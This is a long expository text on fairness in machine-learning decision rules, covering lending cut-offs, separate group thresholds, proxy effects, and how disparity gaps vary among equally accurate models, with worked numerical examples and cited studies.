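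Neither group's error rate changes, so the accuracy gap stays at 11.5 points. No rule based on these four bands can get group B's error rate below 34%. Chen and colleagues would call all of that error noise. An auditor who compared only the groups' accuracy would see no difference between a cut-off that rejects 45% of B's good borrowers and one that rejects 10%.

One gap widens at the lower cut-off: the share of accepted applicants who repay differs between the groups by 13.6 points, up from 3.3. Real credit scores also show this kind of gap. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports that a cut-off of 0.5 in each group gave 88.2% accuracy on one set of credit data, but 91.0% of the accepted white applicants repaid, compared with 78.5% of the accepted Black applicants.

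The example puts an unusually large share of group B right at the cut-off. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested a similar change on a model that predicts which students will finish their programmes, using records from a college in Ontario. They moved a single cut-off from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46. Accuracy stayed nearly flat, as the theory predicts, moving by at most 0.3 points. But the share of students predicted to succeed still differed by 12.2 points between international and domestic students, down from 16.0, and by 11.3 points between students aged 25 to 35 and younger ones, down from 12.8. Only 3.2% of the under-25s and 1.7% of the older group lay between the old and new cut-offs. The change also had a drawback for the students it was supposed to treat better. Advisers contact only the students predicted to drop out, and among under-25s who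 would not finish, the share the model missed rose from 43% to 49%.

### The break-even cut-off

As in hiring, the two kinds of error rarely cost a bank the same. A default can lose it much of the loan, but turning away a good borrower loses it only the profit. Suppose a good loan earns one unit and a default costs k units. The expected gain from lending to someone with a chance p of repaying is:

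expected gain = p − k(1 − p)

The gain is zero when:

p = k / (k + 1)

This break-even cut-off is 0.5 when k is 1, 0.8 when k is 4 and 0.9 when k is 9. An employer who loses more by missing a good applicant than by making a bad hire has a k below 1, and so a cut-off below 0.5. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) restates the general result, which Charles Elkan published in 2001. The best rule accepts everyone whose probability exceeds a value set by the relative losses from the two errors. When someone's probability equals that value, either decision is equally good.

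If k is 1, the bank in the example earns 448 units with either cut-off. If k is 4, it earns 100 units with the cut-off at 0.7 and loses 170 with the cut-off at 0.5, although the two are equally accurate. It would earn the most, 220 units, by accepting only the 0.9 band. That rule classifies only 65.6% of applicants correctly, so the most profitable of the three rules is also the least accurate. It accepts 50% of A and 20% of B, a selection gap of 30 points.

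The flat region moves with the break-even point. A bank with a break-even cut-off of 0.7 (k is then about 2.3) earns the same whether it accepts or rejects the 0.7 band, but its choice there can reduce the disparities much less. Rejecting the band narrows the selection gap from 35 points to 30 by lending to fewer people in both groups, and the gap in false negative rates stays at 31 points. An equally profitable rule with a much smaller gap exists only if a much larger share of one group than of the other is near the break-even point.

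Break-even points can be very high. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports that cut-offs around 0.98 gave the best balance of profit and fairness in a lending model, but greatly reduced access to credit. If the scores were accurate probabilities and profit were the only aim, 0.98 would suit a lender that lost 49 times as much on a default as it earned on a good loan. Knowing that cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 are equally accurate would not help such a lender. Two models are interchangeable only if they are equal on the measure that matters to the decision-maker, whether that is profit, the harm from missed diagnoses or, when the two kinds of error are equally bad, accuracy.

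### Separate cut-offs for each group

A group-aware rule can set a different cut-off for each group. The bank could keep the cut-off at 0.7 for group A and lower it to 0.5 for group B. Accuracy would still be 75.2%. The selection rates would be 75% for A and 80% for B, and the false negative rates would be 13.8% and 10.3%. There would be 156 defaults, compared with 206 if the bank lowered the cut-off for everybody. If the bank drew lots to accept 70 of the 80 people in B's 0.5 band, it would accept exactly 75% of each group.

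The objection is that someone in A with a 50% chance of repaying is refused a loan, while someone in B with the same chance gets one. Discrimination law may forbid this difference in treatment.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises the theory of when separate cut-offs work best, much of it from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. If the aim is to equalise selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, the most accurate rule always uses one cut-off per group. But if the aim is to equalise the share of accepted people who turn out to be qualified, the best rule for one group may be to accept people below a cut-off and reject those above it. Equalising true and false positive rates at the same time may require making some decisions at random.

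### Cruz and Hardt's comparison

Setting cut-offs after training is called postprocessing. Many researchers assumed that because it is so simple, it would perform worse than more elaborate methods, such as altering the data before training or building a limit on group gaps into the training. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this assumption in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* with more than ten thousand training runs.

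Cruz and Hardt thought earlier comparisons had two faults. Rival methods often started from different models, so a method could look fairer just because its scores were better. Researchers also usually required postprocessing to equalise error rates exactly, but let the other methods equalise them approximately. Exact equality can mean that every group but one gets worse decisions than its scores allow, with some of them made at random. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of five points removed any need for randomness.

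To correct the first fault, they invented unprocessing. For each model, including those trained to be fair, they chose the cut-off for each group that gave the highest accuracy, ignoring the gaps. This shows how good the model's scores are. To correct the second, they wrote a program that finds the most accurate set of cut-offs for any permitted gap, and compared methods at the same gap.

The main experiment used five prediction tasks from American census data, including income, employment and health insurance coverage, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The groups were four racial categories. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning method and fairness method. They picked the model with the most accurate scores, without considering fairness, and set separate cut-offs for each group at a range of permitted gaps between groups.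 They chose both the model and the cut-offs on one set of held-out data and measured the results on another.

On all five tasks and at every size of gap, that one model with adjusted cut-offs matched or beat all 1,000 others, within the margin of error. The result also held when they used only the two largest groups, and on a survey of medical spending. They trained 11,000 models in all. On the income task, the most accurate model started with a gap of 38 percentage points between two of the four groups in one of its error rates.

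On three of the five tasks, the model with the best scores came from one of the elaborate fairness methods. Cruz and Hardt infer that where these methods helped, they did so by producing more accurate scores, which any organisation can combine with separate cut-offs. But the methods can be slow to train. One of the best performers took about ten times as long as the model it was built on.

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect this result. They proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best way of equalising error rates. Modern methods probably produce such scores on tables of census data, but they may not on images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. Other researchers have constructed artificial cases where postprocessing does badly. The experiment also covered only gaps in error rates, not whether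 anyone should equalise them.

A more recent experiment is consistent with theirs. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes training models under a fairness limit until the gap fell to a set level, then postprocessing them to reduce it further. On two datasets, one of them the census income data, the combination generally performed between the two methods used alone.

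### How separate cut-offs go wrong

In practice, setting separate cut-offs does not always narrow the gap between groups. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied a popular tool for this, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, to eight evaluations in areas such as lending, education and criminal justice. The tool narrowed the selection gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points. Five of the 14 cases use the same law school data, so the 14 are not independent.

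Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups. One test set, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and their results determined the reported gap. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the tool narrowed all four gaps. In the fifth case, the tool chose its cut-offs on the records used to train the model, a random forest. Random forests combine many decision trees and can fit their training records almost perfectly, so the model's scores on those records were a poor guide to its scores for new people. Those cut-offs widened the gap from 23.5 points to 36.3, while cut-offs chosen on held-out data narrowed it to 0.7.

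An organisation also has to decide which group needs help. McConvey and colleagues tried a method that changes predictions by group for students with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, which amounts to giving the groups different cut-offs. Their version assumed that the smallest group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for a larger share of them, so the gap with domestic students widened from 16.0 points to 20.8. The gap narrowed when the researchers instead used the observed gap to identify the disadvantaged group. Another method set separate cut-offs so that the model predicted success for about half of each group. This flagged about half of all students as at risk, but the college's advisers could handle only between 8% and 25%.

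A classifier can also get worse as its rates become equal across groups. On data from Lending Club, an American loan company, one of Narla's models originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Separate cut-offs brought the ratio to almost exactly 1 by raising the share of predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted.

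Part of the explanation is probably that the tool was maximising balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good borrowers a rule accepts and the share of bad borrowers it rejects. When 80% of borrowers repay, each defaulter counts four times as much as each good borrower. Maximising balanced accuracy then puts the cut-off at a repayment chance of 0.8, even before any attempt to equalise the groups. A lender with a k of 4 would use the same cut-off. Narla notes that the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the fairness constraint.

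The choice of measure can determine whether separate cut-offs appear to help. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) reports that separate cut-offs raised balanced accuracy on two financial datasets, both overall and for the worst-off group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that a tool of this kind lowered the worst-off group's balanced accuracy by 3.2 points and its ordinary accuracy by 13.3 points. A lender would need to know its own k to judge which of those figures mattered.

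### Group-blind rules that work through proxies

Many organisations cannot use group membership when they make a decision, because the law forbids it or they don't have the information. They can still train a group-blind rule to narrow a gap between groups. The main argument against this is that the rule ends up using other features as proxies for group membership, and so becomes a poor approximation of separate cut-offs for each group.

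In the credit example, suppose that 64 of the 80 people from B in the 0.5 band live in the east of the city, but only 20 of the 100 from A do, and that where people live does not predict whether they repay. The bank keeps its cut-off at 0.7 but also accepts people in the 0.5 band who live in the east. It now accepts 77.5% of A and 72% of B. The gap falls to 5.5 points, accuracy is unchanged, and the rule does not use group. But the rule narrows the gap only because address is a proxy for group, and the proxy is imperfect. Sixteen members of B are refused because they live in the west, while 20 members of A with the same chance of repaying get loans because they live in the east.

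To close the last 5.5 points of the gap, the bank would have to accept applicants with even lower scores. If the 0.3 band divides between east and west in the same proportions, the bank would need to accept about 21 of the band's eastern applicants, which would add about eight errors. Some of those 21 would come from A, and accepting them widens the gap, so the bank needs more of these risky loans than if it could pick people from B directly. Separate cut-offs closed the whole gap without any extra errors. The group-blind rule would also lend to people from B with a 30% chance of repaying while refusing others from B with a 50% chance.

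Researchers first noticed these effects in simulations and suspected that they were general. Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, in *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures*, studied the best possible classifiers with equal selection rates. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, credit them with proving the suspicion right for group-blind classifiers. Divol and Gaucher extended the proof to models that predict a number, such as a salary, when there are two groups. The best group-blind prediction for a person with features x depends on only two things. One is the expected outcome, and the other is:

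Δ(x) = (probability of group 1 given x ÷ group 1's share of people) − (probability of group 2 given x ÷ group 2's share of people)

Δ is positive when someone's features are more typical of group 1 and negative when they are more typical of group 2, so it is in effect a guess at the person's group. Divol and Gaucher also prove that the best group-blind rule does not always keep people within a group in order of merit. A rule that uses group membership can always preserve that order.

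Yang and colleagues give a formula that covers both kinds of rule. For equal selection rates, the best rule accepts a person if:

p > c + a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group

Here c is the break-even cut-off. If the bank knows the person's group, one probability is 1 and the others are 0, so the formula gives one cut-off per group. If the bank doesn't know the group, each person's cut-off depends on how much they resemble the members of each group.

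Recent work accepts this account and tries to reduce the resulting disparities. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that guessing each person's group and then applying that group's correction as if the guess were certain generally fails to equalise predictions. The paper's own method uses the probabilities of group membership directly and lets the user accept a partial reduction in the gap in exchange for better predictions. The user must also choose how to distribute the changes. One version adjusts predictions gradually across the whole population, and the other equalises predictions for some people and leaves the rest unchanged.

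This is consistent with Höltgen and Oliver's finding that hiding group membership often narrows a gap with almost no loss of accuracy. They left group membership out of their models but did not train them to reach a particular gap. The proxy problem arises when a developer demands a smaller gap than the remaining features would otherwise produce. A group-blind rule trained to meet that demand treats equally risky applicants differently, as separate cut-offs do, and sometimes gets their group wrong. Someone who rejects separate cut-offs for treating these applicants differently has the same reason to object to such a rule.

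## Measuring how much the gap varies among equally accurate models

A bank that compares cut-offs of 0.7 and 0.5 has looked at only two of the rules it could use. To judge its gap, it needs to know the gaps of other equally accurate models. Suppose its model has a 15-point gap in false negative rates. If the bank trains the same type of model 50 more times and gets gaps from 12 to 19 points, its own gap is typical. The gap is still avoidable if some equally accurate model has a gap of 4 points, even though none of the 50 runs came close to that. If the bank's gap were 6 points while most runs gave about 15, it would be unusually small and would probably grow the next time the bank retrained the model.

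Retraining shows which gaps a training procedure tends to produce, but to find the range of possible gaps, an analyst has to search directly for the equally accurate models with the smallest and largest gaps.

### Setting the tolerance and the measure first

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, define the set of good models by a limit on loss, which is a number for how wrong a model's predictions are on average. A model is in the set if:

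loss(model) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(reference)

The loss can be the error rate, or a measure that also reflects how far each score was from the outcome. If the reference model is wrong about 10% of cases and δ is 5%, the error limit is 10.5%, so the tolerance ε is half a percentage point. The reference is often the model already in use. The set of models also depends on which model types and features the analyst allows.

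The right tolerance depends on how much harm a loss of accuracy would do, but the held-out set must also be large enough to detect a difference as small as the tolerance. If two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 held-out cases, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about one percentage point, so 1,000 cases are too few to enforce a tolerance of a tenth of a point.

Another approach is to count models as equally good unless a statistical test shows a difference between them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) applies this to medical image classifiers, each trained 50 times. For one type of network reading breast ultrasounds, measured accuracy differed by up to 16% between runs. The test also identified two models that were worse, although their scores were not extreme and would probably not have drawn attention. However, the set of equally good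 models grows as the amount of held-out data shrinks, and with few enough cases, almost any two models would pass as equally good.

The analyst should choose the gap measure before seeing any results, because with many models and several measures, some combination will probably look good by chance. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites an analysis in which a single model's fairness scores varied widely with design and evaluation choices, so someone could pick the most flattering score.

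Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, show how much the choice of model can matter. They discuss a 2019 survey that asked people which of three hypothetical skin cancer detectors was fairest. Most chose the one with the highest overall accuracy, 94%, although it was right for 99% of men and only 89% of women. A second detector was right for 92% of men and 90% of women. Forde and colleagues point out that for breast cancer, which is much more common in women, the second detector might miss fewer cases, though we can't tell from accuracy alone.

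### Retraining with different random choices

The easiest method is to retrain the model many times with different random seeds and record the accuracy and the gap each time. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, using census data on 195,665 people in California. They trained a small neural network to predict from ten features whether each person earned more than $50,000. They measured overall performance by the F1 score, which combines the share of high earners the model identifies with the share of its "high earner" predictions that are right. They measured the gap as the average of the differences between women and men in true positive rate and false positive rate.

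Researchers trained 50 networks with every source of randomness varying, 50 with only the starting weights varying, and 50 with only the order of the training cases varying. The F1 score stayed in a narrow range while the error-rate gap varied widely, even when they added methods designed to reduce the gap. Almost all of this variation came from the order of the cases. When they fixed the order and varied the starting weights, the gaps in different runs rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they fixed the starting weights and varied the order, the correlation was 0.04. Employment data and celebrity photographs gave similar results.

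Predictions changed most for women earning over $50,000, the smallest of the four combinations of sex and income. Even after overall performance had settled, the share of these women whose prediction changed at least once was almost twice that of any other group. Women's false negative rate is calculated only from this group, so changes in their predictions directly affect the gap.

### Why the last updates matter

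At each step of training a neural network, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error on one batch of cases. With batches of 128 cases, one pass through the training data, called an epoch, took about 1,070 steps. The program reshuffles the cases before each new epoch. Ganesh and colleagues ran 300 epochs, although performance had settled before the hundredth.

After that point the steps no longer improve the model much, but each one still moves the boundary slightly to fit the latest batch. If a group makes up 10% of the cases, a batch of 128 contains about 13 of its members on average, but often as few as 6 or as many as 20. A few batches with many members of the group can move the boundary in its favour, and later batches can move it back. The final gap therefore depends partly on which cases came last. Longer training doesn't solve the problem, as the gap was still changing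 when the researchers extended one run to 3,000 epochs.

They tested this by taking 1,000 saved versions of the network from different runs and training them all on the same sequence of batches. Within one epoch, the gaps had moved close to the same value, regardless of the earlier training. They could also shrink or widen the gap by changing the mix of women in the last batches. When those batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women, the gap shrank about as much as it did under methods designed to reduce it. When they contained three low-earning women for every high-earning one, the gap grew, and overall performance barely changed. A developer could therefore widen a gap on purpose without anyone noticing from the accuracy figures.

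Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring the spread with a single training run instead of many, which took about a fiftieth of the computing in their experiments. Versions of the model saved between epochs 100 and 300 of one run had almost the same distribution of gaps as 200 separate runs. But this method works only if training continues for many epochs after performance settles, and developers often train large networks for only one or a few epochs.

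### Other evidence from retraining

Forde and colleagues trained a chest X-ray classifier 50 times, changing only the order of the images. They compared results for conditions with more than 50 test cases in each sex. AUC, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well scores rank patients, varied by at most 0.023 for any condition. But the true positive rates of men and women differed by as much as 28.9 percentage points, and for one condition this gap varied by 22.6 percentage points between runs.

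These figures probably overstate the variation among equally accurate models. Each of the 50 models had its own cut-off, set on training data. Differences between these cut-offs could explain some of the variation in true positive rates, but they don't affect the ranking measure. Fifty patients is also a small sample for estimating a rate.

The gap can also vary with which people are in the training data, not just with the random seed. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models per task, each on a different random resample of the training cases, and repeated this for ten divisions into training and test data. One task was predicting reoffending from the records of defendants in Florida. The gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants averaged 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. This average was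 much smaller than the gaps that many papers report from a few models. Most other tasks also showed little or no gap once the researchers accounted for this variation, although a task using a well-known set of census records was an exception.

Cooper and colleagues conclude that research should judge the whole distribution of models rather than a single model. That seems right for deciding whether a training procedure disadvantages a group. But a lender normally uses one model, and its applicants face that model's gap, whatever the average gap across models. Cooper and colleagues propose combining many models and making no prediction where they disagree too much, which also affects how consistently the system treats individuals.

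### Large neural networks

Retraining a large network with different random seeds can change its accuracy too much for the runs to count as equally good. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) retrained language models with five seeds on standard sets of language tasks. On one task, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2). An analyst should therefore drop any run outside the accuracy tolerance before comparing gaps.

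Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured gaps directly in a speech recogniser with two billion weights. Because the recogniser produces text rather than a yes-or-no answer, they compared groups by word error rate, the number of wrong words relative to the number spoken. They adapted the model on 460 hours of recorded speech, varying the random seed and how strongly the model compresses the audio. Their main measure was the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. They chose this measure, and a rule for when to drop it, before looking at any results.

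In a balanced comparison of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. Across six seeds, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points. The usual confidence interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide, so reporting one run with that interval would greatly understate the uncertainty. For gaps by gender and age, however, compression mattered far more than the seed.

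On held-out speech similar to their training data, the six models' word error rates differed by only 0.04 points. On a public collection with a wider range of speakers, they differed by 8.57 points. A developer would probably run the first kind of test, where the models were about equally accurate. The differences in overall accuracy on the public collection explain some of the variation in the gaps. After the researchers adjusted for overall accuracy, nearly all the variation in one measure of the accent gap disappeared, but 81% of the variation in the ethnicity gap remained. Doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the effect of the random seed but didn't remove it.

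Their results also give a rule for comparing two systems when there is only one run of each. If σ is the standard deviation of the gap across seeds, the difference between the two gaps should exceed:

1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

For the ethnicity gap, σ was 0.108, so a difference below 0.30 could easily be due to the seed. Ginjala and colleagues warn that six runs estimate σ only roughly and that developers need to re-estimate it for their own model and data. They studied one family of models, in English. A check on a version with eight billion weights found the same contrast in overall accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar speech, but this is limited evidence about large networks.

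### Computing the smallest and largest gaps

Even thousands of retrained models could miss the largest and smallest gaps, because training favours accuracy and seldom produces a model with an unusual gap. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that models found by randomly sampling the set of good models are much less fair than those found by a deliberate search. Listing the whole set is also generally intractable, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*.

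Coston and colleagues instead solve two problems:

minimise disparity(model), subject to loss(model) ≤ (1 + δ) × loss(reference)

maximise disparity(model), subject to the same limit

The disparity is the difference between two groups' average scores. Taken over everyone, it is the counterpart of the selection gap. Taken only over people with a given true outcome, it is the counterpart of an error-rate gap. To solve the first problem, they combine the disparity and the limit into one quantity, called a Lagrangian:

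L = disparity + λ × (loss − limit)

Here λ is a price on loss. The method works like a game between one player who chooses the model to make L small and another who sets λ to make L large:

1. Start with some λ and train a model to minimise L. This is like ordinary training, except that each case's weight reflects both its effect on the disparity and λ times its effect on the loss.
2. If the model's loss is over the limit, raise λ. If it is under, lower λ.
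3. Train again with the new λ, and average the models so far by treating them as a mixture that uses each one equally often.
4. Stop when neither player could improve their result by more than a small set amount.

For the largest disparity, the analyst reverses the sign of the disparity and repeats the steps.

In the example of the bank with four bands of applicants, the disparity is the selection gap and the loss is the error rate. The bank's cut-off at 0.5 gives an error rate of 24.8% and a selection gap of 7.5 points. If δ is 1%, the limit on the error rate is about 25.05%. Accepting the 0.3 band too would mean accepting everybody, which would close the gap but raise the error rate by 5.6 points. When λ is 2, those 5.6 points count as 11.2, more than the 7.5-point reduction in the gap, so keeping the cut-off at 0.5 is best. When λ is 1, they count as only 5.6, so accepting everybody is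 best, but that breaks the limit. The method therefore uses a λ of about 1.34, where both rules do equally well, and mixes them. Applying the 0.5 cut-off to a random 95.6% of applicants and accepting the rest brings the error rate up to the limit and the gap down to about 7.2 points. The largest gap within the limit is 35 points, from the cut-off at 0.7, so the gap ranges from about 7.2 to 35 points among equally accurate rules based on these bands.

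As in this example, Coston and colleagues' method can return a random mixture of models, although they show how to reduce the mixture to at most two models. A mixture is fine for measuring a range, but a lender may not want to choose at random which model scores an applicant.

### A credit model and a court tool

In 2021, Coston and colleagues applied the method to 7,414 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. They compared applicants from the most disadvantaged quarter of regions, who made up 21.7% of applications and 19.7% of funded loans, with everyone else. The bank had funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Since nobody knows whether applicants without funded loans would have repaid, the researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults from patterns in the bank's records. Their method reduced the gap in average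 predicted risk between the two groups while ranking applicants about as well as the reference models. But a version trained only on funded loans had a smaller gap than its reference model on the training data and a larger one on new applicants.

The same paper reports results for predicting violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities, a task with no missing outcomes. The most accurate linear model had a gap of 0.339 between majority-white communities and the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Allowing 1% more training loss reduced the gap to 0.299, 5% to 0.286 and 10% to 0.266, so more than half of the total reduction came from the first 1%.

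Coston and colleagues also used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to audit COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Their good models were logistic regressions that used only age and number of previous offences and had a training loss within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows the average score of Black defendants minus that of white defendants on test data.

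| Defendants included | Smallest among good models | Largest among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger disparity than any of the good models on all three measures. Among all defendants, the range includes zero, so a good model could give both groups the same average score. In the other two rows, the smallest disparity is above zero, so the good models can reduce the gap but not eliminate it.

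COMPAS's disparity can fall outside the range for models that perform as well because COMPAS uses up to 137 features and need not belong to the type of model the researchers searched. The result is good evidence that simpler models could match its performance with a smaller disparity, but the comparison covers only good models of this type. These models also differed in performance. On test data, COMPAS had a loss of 0.102, compared with 0.095 for the model with the smallest disparity among all defendants and 0.067 for the one with the largest. Because COMPAS's loss was relatively poor, the limit on loss was generous, and a stricter reference model would have given a narrower range of disparities.

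The result also depends on which groups are compared. Between defendants under 25 and older defendants, COMPAS's disparity was 0.173, well inside the range of −0.296 to 0.433 among equally accurate models.

### Exact ranges

Coston and colleagues' method uses a smooth loss as a stand-in for the number of errors. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, argue that such stand-ins tend to understate the range of gaps. They count errors directly and use optimisation software that can prove no model of the chosen type has a smaller or larger gap on the training data than those it finds. This approach scales poorly, and they trained on samples of only 500 people.

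One of their tasks was to predict which credit card holders in Taiwan would default. They first used scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for each feature. At the strictest tolerance, the gap in predicted default rates ranged from 16.0 percentage points against women to 5.9 against men, averaged over five samples. For decision diagrams, which are like decision trees whose branches can rejoin, the gap ranged from 27.9 percentage points against women to 19.3 against men. Looser tolerances widened both ranges.

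These tolerances are not comparable with Coston and colleagues'. Langlade and colleagues' 1% means 1% of the way from the best model's error rate to the error rate of a rule that predicts the more common outcome for everyone. If those rates were 15% and 22%, the highest error rate allowed would be 15.07%, whereas Coston and colleagues' δ of 1% would allow 15.15%.

The gap varied less among simpler models. With at most nine features or constants in the scoring system and a 10% tolerance, it ranged on average from 12.4 to 0.9 points against women. The 0.9 is an average over five samples with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so some of the samples must have allowed a model with no disparity against women. Langlade and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a disparity against women is inevitable under these limits.

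The range can also differ between places. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* tested 50 good models separately on the data of several participants who had trained together without pooling their records. The spread of accuracy and selection gaps varied between participants. A national bank could therefore find that a model with a small gap overall has a large one in one region.

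### When small groups make noise look like variation

A gap measured on held-out data is an estimate. For false negative rates, its standard error is:

√( rA(1 − rA)/nA + rB(1 − rB)/nB )

Here r is each group's false negative rate and n is its number of qualified people in the held-out data. If both rates are 20% and the data includes 2,000 qualified people from A and 200 from B, the 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus about 6 percentage points. With only 20 from B, the margin is about 18 points.

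In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) work out when a group is too small to provide significant evidence that a classifier disadvantages it. They use a formula for the selection gap in large groups and a Bayesian method for small ones, where the formula is unreliable. If a classifier rejects 30% of people overall, it would have to reject at least 6 members of a group of 10 for the evidence to be significant. If it rejects half of people overall, it would have to reject 9 of the 10. If it rejects 90% overall, the group needs at least 35 members, and the classifier would have to reject everyone in a group of that size.

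Comparing many models on the same people removes some of this noise but not all of it. Suppose 50 models have the same false negative rate for group B in the population, and any two of them make different decisions for about 10% of its qualified members. If the held-out data contain 20 qualified members of group B, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically be about 20 points apart because of who is in the sample. With 2,000, they will be about 2 points apart. An analyst with the smaller sample could easily conclude that the choice of model greatly affects group B's false negative rate when it has no effect on it.

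Computed ranges have a worse version of this problem, because the software searches for the model with the most extreme gap in the data it is given. With a sample of 500, some of that gap will be due to chance. A model can also appear to meet an accuracy tolerance that it doesn't meet in use. One of Langlade and colleagues' scoring systems was 84.2% accurate on its training data but 80% accurate on new cases. Both ends of a computed range need checking on data that wasn't used to find them.

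More held-out data can show whether the variation reflects differences between the models or just sampling noise. Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their set of recordings for comparing accents from 2,333 to 8,998. The confidence interval for a single run became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.22, so the models did differ. An analyst who cannot get more data can randomly split the held-out cases in half and measure every model's gap on each half. If the models differ, those with large gaps on one half will tend to have large gaps on the other.

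## How far a gap can shrink before accuracy has to fall

Coston et al. and Langlade et al. computed ranges for particular datasets and types of model. A more general limit exists because a gap can shrink only if the model's decisions change for some people, and each change lowers accuracy by a certain amount, which may be zero.

### The cost of reversing one decision

Accepting someone with a chance p of being qualified, rather than rejecting them, changes the expected number of correct decisions by 2p − 1. Reversing the most accurate decision, in either direction, therefore costs:

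cost of a reversal = |2p − 1|

The bars mean dropping any minus sign, so a reversal costs 0.1 of a correct decision whether p is 0.55 or 0.45. These costs add up across people, so for any model:

accuracy = best possible accuracy − (sum of |2p − 1| over everyone whose decision is reversed ÷ number of people)

A model is within a tolerance ε of the best possible one if its reversals of that model's decisions lower accuracy by no more than ε in total. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* uses this limit to find the smallest possible selection gap. If group A has the higher selection rate, only two kinds of reversal help. Rejecting an accepted member of A lowers A's rate by 1 divided by the size of A, and accepting a rejected member of B raises B's rate by 1 divided by the size of B. Within a group, every helpful reversal closes the gap by the same amount, so the best plan starts with the people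 whose chances are closest to one half, because reversing their decisions lowers accuracy the least.

Reversals in different groups should be compared by how much accuracy they lose per point of gap closed. If group A has 800 members and group B has 200, reversing one decision in B moves the gap four times as far as reversing one in A. Accepting someone from B with a 30% chance of repaying loses 0.4 correct decisions on average, while rejecting someone from A with a 55% chance loses 0.1, so both reversals lose the same amount of accuracy per point of gap closed.

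Gaps in false negative or false positive rates are slightly harder to minimize, because some reversed decisions within a group now change the gap more than others. Accepting someone who is probably qualified lowers a group's false negative rate more than accepting someone who probably isn't. The method therefore ranks people by how much reversing the decision about them would narrow the gap per unit of accuracy lost. When there are many people, the resulting gap is very close to the smallest possible.

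Since the cheap reversals come first, each further point of gap costs more than the last. Suppose that near the cut-off, each hundredth of the score scale holds 1% of each group. The cheapest way to shrink the selection gap then costs:

accuracy lost = A's share of people × B's share of people × (reduction in gap)²

With groups of 80% and 20%, closing 10 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.16 points, and closing 20 points lowers it by 0.64. Letting accuracy fall by half a point is enough to close almost 18 points, but closing twice as much requires four times the drop in accuracy. This would explain why, in Coston and colleagues' crime data, more than half of the total reduction came with the first 1% of extra loss.

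### A random good model against the fairest one

If most models within the tolerance had small gaps, a developer could pick one on accuracy and expect its gap to be small. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* tests this on three datasets: 1,000 German credit applicants, 46,443 American census records and 184,308 health records. It compares women with men in the first two, and people over 60 with everyone else in the third. The researchers estimated each person's p with logistic regression, and a more flexible model gave much the same results.

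They counted every possible assignment of decisions to people as a model, which gives 2 to the power of N models for N people. To draw good models at random, their program started from the most accurate one and went through the people repeatedly in random order. It reversed each person's decision with probability one half, unless the reversal would have exceeded the tolerance. They kept 950 models for each dataset and tolerance, and compared these with the model with the smallest gap.

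The fairest model closed the selection gap completely while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy on the German and health data, and slightly more than two points on the census data. Random models at the same tolerance did not come close to closing the gap, because random reversals go in both directions in both groups and their effects largely cancel. Random selection helped most on the German data, where the fairest of 40 random models, with a tolerance of two points, would have a selection gap 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. On the health data, random draws from all possible models barely reduced the gap, though random draws of logistic regression models reduced it more.

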